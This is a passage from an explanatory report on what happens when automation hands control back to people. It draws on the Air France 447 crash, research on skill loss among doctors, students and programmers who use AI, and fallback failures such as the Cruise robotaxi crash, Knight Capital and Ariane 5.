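| 263 | Hits the sea | |

The climb slowed the aircraft, which had been flying at about 240 metres per second, near Mach 0.8. If thrust balances drag, v₂² = v₁² − 2gh, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the climb, g is gravity and h is the height gained. A climb of 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, would cut the speed to about 200 metres per second. The real loss was greater, because thrust was low and drag increased as the wings met the air at a steeper angle.

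The cockpit displays and alerts were confusing. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The screen listed several faults but not unreliable airspeed, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director bars disappeared, then returned, and were indicating a climb by the time of the stall warning. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed those bars and may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast. That belief would explain why he later reduced thrust to idle.

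The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. This nearly worked, and two seconds before the continuous stall warning, the nose had come down to about 6° and the roll was under control. But the two pilots' sidesticks do not move together, so neither can easily see what the other is doing, and the second pilot was by then calling the captain.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the computers had rejected the sensor readings it depended on. When the pilot flying finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to him to bring the alarm back. The captain returned to the cockpit while the warning kept starting and stopping, and he did not recognise the stall either.

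BEA does not say when recovery became impossible. Nine seconds into the continuous warning, a descent could still have returned the aircraft to normal flight. About a minute later, with the wings meeting the air at around 40°, only "an extremely purposeful crew" that understood the situation could perhaps have saved it. A more exact limit would be hard to calculate because the simulation model was valid only for conditions covered by test flights, and the aircraft was by then outside them.

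On China Airlines 006, the autopilot masked a growing problem until the aircraft was banked at 64°. On Air France 447, the aircraft was well within the range of recoverable states when the autopilot handed back control, and the crew's inputs took it out of that range. An earlier handback would not have helped. However, the crew could act only on the information they had at handback, which was in much worse condition than the aircraft.

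Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator less than six months earlier. The exercise was set just after take-off, with the normal flight controls and no alarms. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, and they knew when each one was coming.

### The crews that recovered

BEA also examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and every aircraft stayed within its normal flight limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The false readings lasted up to three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left-hand display of Air France 447.

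As far as BEA could tell, none of these crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem correctly. They held a cruising attitude or descended to gain margin, and the readings came back. A correct diagnosis matters less when a single response is safe for most of the likely faults. The crews didn't need to know why the readings were wrong, provided they kept pitch and thrust roughly unchanged.

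When a TAM A330 lost its airspeed readings in 2003, both pilots made much the same first mistake as the Air France crew. They pulled back on their sidesticks, and the nose rose by 8°. The stall warning sounded several times, but unlike the Air France crew, they responded each time by pushing the nose down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes.

Counting the TAM flight, BEA's report describes 14 recoveries from this fault and one fatal failure. The real failure rate is probably lower than one in 15, because investigators knew of several other events but had too little information to study them, and crews may not have reported some brief ones. Someone who read only accident reports would find just the failure, because a successful takeover usually leads to no inquiry and often leaves no published record. Landman and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation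 surprises pilots quite often, mostly without consequences.

Successful recoveries can also be misleading. Two of the 13 flights count as recoveries but were partly luck, because the crews re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed with each other but were both wrong. BEA warns that the autopilot could then make control movements unsuited to the aircraft's actual speed. Better estimates would come from records of ordinary flights, including those on which a crew dealt with a fault and carried on. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US regulator on how crews manage automated flight, used operational data as well as safety data to reach its 29 findings.

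### Training for the unexpected

American and European regulators have added startle and surprise to upset prevention and recovery training, in which pilots practise recovering from stalls and extreme attitudes. The FAA's recommended stall recovery starts with disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle. The pilot then pushes the nose down until the signs of a stall have gone, and only then levels the wings and adjusts the thrust. On Air France 447, the pilot flying added thrust and tried to keep the wings level, but left out the most important step, pushing the nose down.

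Licence checks change more slowly. Regulations require standard scenarios, which treat pilots equally but also let them know roughly what to expect. The BEA criticised simulator training for this predictability, because trainees who expect a failure cannot learn how they would react to a surprise.

Less predictable training seems to help pilots handle surprises. In one simulator experiment, pilots who trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots who trained on predictable ones. The two groups did not differ significantly on the control tests.

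Landman (2023) reports a trial of another training method relevant to handbacks. One group of pilots flew the simulator into a stall and felt it develop before recovering. The other group started in a frozen simulation of a stall and had to recover as soon as it began to move. In a surprise test afterwards, the pilots who had felt the stall develop pushed the nose down less aggressively, but also felt more short of time. They were better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Landman concludes that letting a stall develop is good for training, even though it briefly breaks the rule to recover at once. The evidence for this is mixed. A gentler push avoids overstressing the aircraft, but could be too weak in a deep stall.

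Some pilots also learn a set routine for collecting themselves after a shock. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed airline pilots about using such a routine on real flights. A survey can show whether pilots find the routine usable, but not whether it improves their flying.

Practising by hand on passenger flights is cheap and realistic but carries some risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in good weather. They let the speed drop too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. The pilots Ebbatson interviewed called it a "catch 22" because they risk a mistake if they switch off the automation and risk losing their skills if they don't. Casner and colleagues found that 11 of their 16 pilots sometimes flew without the autopilot but kept the flight director on. The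 researchers think this is too easy to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. They also recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, possibly on ordinary computers, which would put no passengers at risk.

Long-haul crews get the fewest chances to practise flying by hand. *Flying the Needles* suggests giving them extra training or mixing long-haul and short-haul flying. The captain of Air France 447 had flown 346 hours in the previous six months but made only 18 landings. The more experienced of the two co-pilots had not landed an A330 for almost three months before the trip, and had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to meet the recent-experience rule for his licence. He met the rule, but it did not require hand flying at 35,000 feet, and his training had not included it.

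## Loss of skill when AI does the work in medicine, software and study

Most people who use AI at work don't get the regular tests that airline pilots do. A doctor may go for years without anyone checking how well they work with the AI switched off, and a junior programmer may start using AI before learning the job. In study and programming, several randomised trials show that people who let AI do the work learn less. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker and comes mainly from colonoscopy, where the two main studies disagree.

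### Losing a skill and never learning it

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person once had. A radiologist who read scans alone for ten years and then used AI for five may have become worse at finding tumours unaided. A colleague who has used AI since the first day of training may never have learned to find them unaided. Ke and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling". Practice may bring back a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs full training. Bainbridge worried that later generations of plant operators might never learn the skills they needed.

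Overreliance is a separate problem that arises while the AI is working, when people accept wrong outputs they could have caught. Studies of people using AI can measure this without showing what those people could do alone. For example, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. Neither figure shows how well they would read scans if the AI failed. Each radiologist's workload also doubled, so after a failure they might have to read twice as many scans unaided as they used to.

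Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ for what they can do unaided after a period of using AI. To show that AI caused a loss, researchers also need the same two measurements from people who didn't use it:

effect of AI = (K₁ − K₀ for users) − (K₁ − K₀ for non-users)

Suppose doctors working unaided find growths in 30% of patients before their hospital introduces AI and in 25% afterwards. If the rate at a similar hospital without AI falls from 30% to 27% over the same months because patients are younger, only two of the five lost points are due to the AI. When researchers assign the AI at random, the groups start out roughly equal, so they can simply compare K₁ between the groups.

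### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. If the software fails, the doctor does the same job on the same patients without the marks, so the unaided detection rate directly measures how well the fallback works.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the procedure's date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with AI available. The 19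 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Procedures without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

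The study had no comparison group of doctors at centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The workload also rose after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether anyone hurried.

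Two other results in the paper suggest caution. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before it arrived. Lost skill should matter less when software is marking the suspicious spots, so something may have lowered detection in all procedures. The fall also differed sharply by sex, from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Part of this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues raise that possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

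*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that the numbers of adenomas and advanced adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per procedure also fell by a fifth, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance, and advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could not have ruled out an equal fall in them.

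Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. If so, they are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in that time. The researchers suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. Either problem would harm patients. A reminder to concentrate might fix inattention, but it would do little to restore a lost skill.

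### Colonoscopy in Norway

The nearest thing to a replication found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian team counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results. Yuichi Mori also worked on the original study.

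| Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards, their rate was about the same as before AI, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few procedures in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often after AI than before and three less often. The odds ratio for this group was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is still possible. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, and both results are compatible with a true odds ratio of about 0.8.

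The Polish doctors were also tested while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies each after losing the AI, so their overall results could hide an initial dip in performance. When an AI system fails unexpectedly, the first few patients are the ones at risk, and the Polish conditions are closer to that situation.

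Other studies found stable or better performance. Pedersen and colleagues report that in a study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), detection without AI held up for three years after AI was introduced, although doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors therefore looks unlikely, while a temporary one is plausible but unproven.

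### School mathematics

Trials with students can assign AI at random, which gives stronger evidence of whether it causes a loss of skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on problems and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a "tutor" version that gave hints but withheld the answers.

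Students with the ordinary chat program scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the book group averaged about 0.32 in the exam on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary chat program lowered this by 0.054.

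Students had mostly asked the chat program for answers and missed the practice. The program was correct only about half the time, but the researchers concluded that learning its mistakes was not the main cause of the lower exam results, after checking whether results were worst on the topics where it made the most errors. Students who had used the ordinary program did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. If people can't tell that their skill is weak, an organisation can't rely on them to report that they are unfit to take over.

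### When the AI disappears without warning

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something closer to a sudden handback. In three trials, people recruited online solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three questions. All participants could skip questions.

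| Last three questions | Correct, after losing AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the gap, because the researchers excluded people who got too few early answers right, and AI could help weak participants pass that check. In the second trial, the researchers avoided this problem by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap in correct answers was smaller, and the difference in skipping was not significant.

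In each trial, the extra skipping was about half as large as the fall in correct answers, so much of the problem may have been that people stopped trying. People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so these results are about motivation and missed practice more than deskilling. The participants also had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas a doctor in the middle of an operation has much stronger reasons to keep going. Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after the AI was removed, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts.

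*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People worked alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Their scores while using the AI consistently overstated how well they later did alone, so an employer who saw only the assisted work would expect too much of them as a fallback.

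AI can also improve unaided performance. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access. But when Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

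### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts.

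The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, but it is about 15% of the available points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI had more practice at it. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

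Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
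| Began with a question or two and ended by having it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to it, and scored far higher. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been more interested or more able from the start. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it.

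The people in this trial failed to acquire a skill in an hour, which doesn't show that experienced programmers lose what they know. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents that write whole programs, because people then do even less of the work, but they did not test this.

The quiz also leaves out much of what an engineer does when a service fails at night, such as finding a fault in a large system, under pressure, often in code that someone else wrote. Knowing the code helps, and AI may reduce that knowledge too. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 55 students wrote programs with or without ChatGPT. Two days later, 41% of those who had used ChatGPT could not recall any line of what they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

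### Ordinary work and handed-back cases

When an AI system fails completely, people take back all the work, and their average unaided performance is a good guide to how they will do. The average is less useful when the system hands back only the hard cases. The person in the earlier example was right on 66% of hard cases and 90% of all cases. Suppose a later test puts them at 87% overall. If they got worse only on hard cases, which are a fifth of the total, the three-point drop overall means their accuracy on hard cases fell 15 points, to 51%. If they got worse only on easy cases, they are as good as before on the cases the system hands back. A test of ordinary work can't show which happened unless it reports hard cases separately.

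Most of these experiments also gave people a fresh problem. A person who takes over from an AI system may instead inherit a half-finished one and have to work out what the AI has already done, so the trials probably understate how hard that is.

### Keeping skills in use

Designing the AI to give hints has the best support, because Bastani and colleagues tested it in a randomized experiment. The hints prevented the loss on the exam, but students who got them did no better than those who had only books. The design also depended on teachers, who supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. In most work nobody knows the solution in advance, so the method is easier to use in training than on the job.

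People could also attempt the task before the AI responds. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan summarises, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A radiologist could similarly record a reading before seeing the AI's, which would also give the hospital a continuous record of unaided accuracy but would use some of the time that the AI saves.

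Giving students too little help can also fail. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan also summarizes, students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect.

The colonoscopy evidence is not encouraging for the most obvious remedy, regular work without AI. The Polish doctors did 47% of their procedures without AI after its introduction, so if using AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. None of these studies varied how often people practised without AI, so they can't show whether a day a week or a day a month would be enough. The closest evidence is Ebbatson's finding that pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier speed.

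Days without AI can also be used to measure the fallback, but this requires many procedures. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before and 34 after. A group of hospitals could pool its results to find out whether its doctors were getting worse overall, but it would take years to tell from detection rates whether a particular doctor was getting worse. Testing each doctor on recorded procedures with known adenomas, including some that the AI had missed, would give an answer much sooner.

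## Rule-based fallbacks and duplicate systems

Unlike a human operator, a fixed rule doesn't get bored, lose its skills or need time to regain attention. It responds the same way every time, even in an emergency its designers didn't anticipate. Rule-based fallbacks have an excellent record where engineers could give them a known safe state to aim for, sensors that keep working when the main system fails, and a rule that suits the system's state when they take over. Where one of these was missing, some fallbacks have turned a manageable situation into a disaster.

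### Emergency shutdown in chemical plants

Many industrial chemicals give off heat as they react. If the cooling fails, the reactor warms up, the reaction speeds up and gives off still more heat, and the vessel can burst. Normally a control system prevents this by adjusting the cooling. Many plants also have a safety-instrumented system, which does nothing until a measurement crosses a set limit and then shuts down part of the process. It typically has its own thermometer, small computer and valve. For example, if its thermometer reaches 150°C, the system closes the valve that lets chemicals in.

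Engineers often choose a valve that compressed air holds open against a spring. If the air or electricity fails, the spring closes the valve. Many faults in the fallback therefore cause a needless shutdown, which is expensive but safe. The rule also works without a diagnosis, because cutting off the feed helps whether a pump has broken or the control system has gone wrong. But a vessel that already holds enough chemicals for a runaway reaction will keep heating after the valve closes, so its fallback has to do more, such as adding a substance that stops the reaction.

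The industry's main standard, IEC 61511, has something that Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act lack, which is a numerical target for how often the fallback may fail. At "safety integrity level 2", for example, a shutdown function must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and staff test the system every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so:

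probability of failure when needed ≈ λT/2

With 0.02 faults a year and a yearly test, the probability is 1%. Testing every three months reduces it to 0.25%.

The tests matter because an idle fallback can break without anyone noticing. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

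### Automatic recovery in aircraft

In an aircraft, the fallback has to keep the plane flying. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 fighter takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

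Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the US Air Force's Airman magazine, describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds before the system pulled it out of the dive. The same manoeuvre works for a pilot who is disoriented or staring at a target, because in each case the aircraft is about to hit the ground and needs to climb.

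The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would hardly tolerate a system that kept taking the controls, which is why it takes over so late. It can wait that long because the computer needs no time to assess the situation.

In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those had been independent samples of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.2%, but the testers chose the situations. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in service by July 2020. The Air Force had earlier predicted that it would save ten lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives a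 later count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These counts include only successes, so they don't give a success rate, although an AFRL expert says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that first received it. The system relies on GPS and a map, and presumably can't avoid an obstacle that the map leaves out.

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft in an emergency, picks an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. Its first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver.

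The automated radio message wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation". Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were watching Autoland, ready to take over. They left it engaged because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The wrong diagnosis did no harm, because landing at a nearby airport was a sensible response whether or not the pilots were conscious. One success is weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail, and these pilots could have stepped in if it had.

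### The Cruise crash

In automated driving, the usual safe state is a stable stop called a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name. A designer still has to decide where the car should stop and whether it should move to get there.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the car's decisions in a technical report, which Cruise (2024) published in a regulatory filing:

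1. Had there been a collision? The software correctly detected one.
2. What had the car hit? The software had lost track of her as a pedestrian, but it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so this made no difference to the response.
3. Where was the impact? The software looked up the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had a view only of her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that she was at the side of the car, when she was in front of it.
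4. How should the car respond? A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision counted as less severe and called for a stop in the outermost lane.
5. Was the car already in the outermost lane? It was, but an error in the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position.
6. The car moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact, about a twentieth of a second after coming to a halt.

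A correct answer at step 3 or step 5 would apparently have kept the car still. Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so the system worked as designed. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

The fallback depended on the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A cruder signal eventually stopped the car: its wheels began to turn by different amounts because her body was holding it back. At 5.8 seconds this mismatch put the car into a degraded state that triggered a stop, and it came to rest three seconds later. Without that stop, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

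A member of Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for such help and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic in earlier incidents may have pushed the designers towards pulling over quickly.

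Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the software and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet could drive for years without encountering the situation, so finding the flaw in advance would have required someone to think of a person lying on the road in front of the car. The company said its updated software would have kept the car still.

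### The Wuhan stoppage

Staying still can be dangerous too. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 taxis were affected, Reuters (2026) reported. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers waited up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

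Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger stuck on an elevated stretch of ring road. The car had come to a stable stop and its doors opened, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic passing close by made it unsafe to leave. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

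Nobody has officially established the cause. The police reported a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the failure was more likely in the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems than in the driving software. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), stated this as fact and added that the lost link had triggered a minimal-risk stop, but it named no source. In early September, Apollo Go still had not published the specific cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

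If Zhu is right, the cars may still have been able to sense their surroundings and steer, and could have driven themselves to the side of the road. A lost link would also have cut them off from the people who were supposed to help, so the fault that triggered the stop would have disabled the next fallback too, in every affected car at once. A hundred cars stopped in their lanes can block a city's main roads, where one would only be a nuisance. This also happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

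A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The authorities were allowing new permits again by July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes new ones in October. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly on simpler suburban roads. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car that loses its connection or its remote assistance to handle the situation with its own systems.

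The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while the Wuhan cars should have moved if they could. Changing the rule to prevent one of these failures could easily make the other more likely. A better rule would depend on the starting state. For example, it could tell the car to move out of traffic unless it may have hit someone. The car would then have to detect whether it has hit someone, and roughly where that person is.

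### Knight Capital

Some systems have no safe state to stop in. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital introduced new software for sending orders to the stock market, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that switched on a disused function on that server. The function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

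The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later reported that Knight's staff, while looking for the cause, removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a standard fallback in software, but here the fault was in the previous version.

In about 45 minutes, the system made some 4 million trades. When it stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Stopping the program didn't remove these positions. The firm lost more than $460 million and needed a $400 million emergency investment within days to survive.

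An off switch would have been an adequate fallback in the first minute, when the positions were small. For it to remain adequate, something had to stop the trading before the positions grew beyond what the firm could afford to unwind. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were accumulating, but according to the SEC, no automated control enforced it.

### Backups that fail with the main system

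A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or input disables both the main system and its backup. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the classic case. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, so that the second could take over if the first failed. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The number had stayed within this limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and both units failed.

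The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but it was still running about 37 seconds into the flight, when the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. The main unit shut down less than a tenth of a second later and sent an error report, which the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up.

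The official inquiry traced the shutdowns to an assumption that faults would be random hardware failures. Switching off a broken unit and using its twin is a good plan for those failures, but it doesn't protect against software errors, because two identical programs given the same input will make the same mistake.

Britain's air traffic control had a similar failure on 28 August 2023. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed two navigation points with the code DVL, one in North Dakota and one in France. The software that prepares flight plans for British controllers had to find where the route left UK airspace. It matched the French point to the one in North Dakota and got a route that left the country before entering it. The software could not process this route and shut itself down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup took over, received the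 same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

Stopping was safe in that controllers never received bad data, and about four hours of stored plans gave staff some time. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at a small fraction of the normal rate, so they limited the number of flights. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. An on-call engineer took an hour and a half to travel to the site, and staff didn't ask the software's manufacturer for help for more than four hours. A rule that set aside any plan the software couldn't process and passed it to a person would have left staff with one flight to deal with.

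Reliability engineers allow for such failures with a number called β, the share of faults that hit all copies at once. Take the shutdown system above, which fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If a second copy failed independently, both would be broken about 0.013% of the time, or (λT)²/3. If β is 10%, the formula becomes:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

This gives about 0.11%, more than eight times as much, and common-cause failures account for nine-tenths of it. Adding a third copy would reduce the total only to 0.10%. For the software errors on Ariane 5 and in British air traffic control, β was effectively 100%, so more copies would not have helped.

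### Programs written by separate teams

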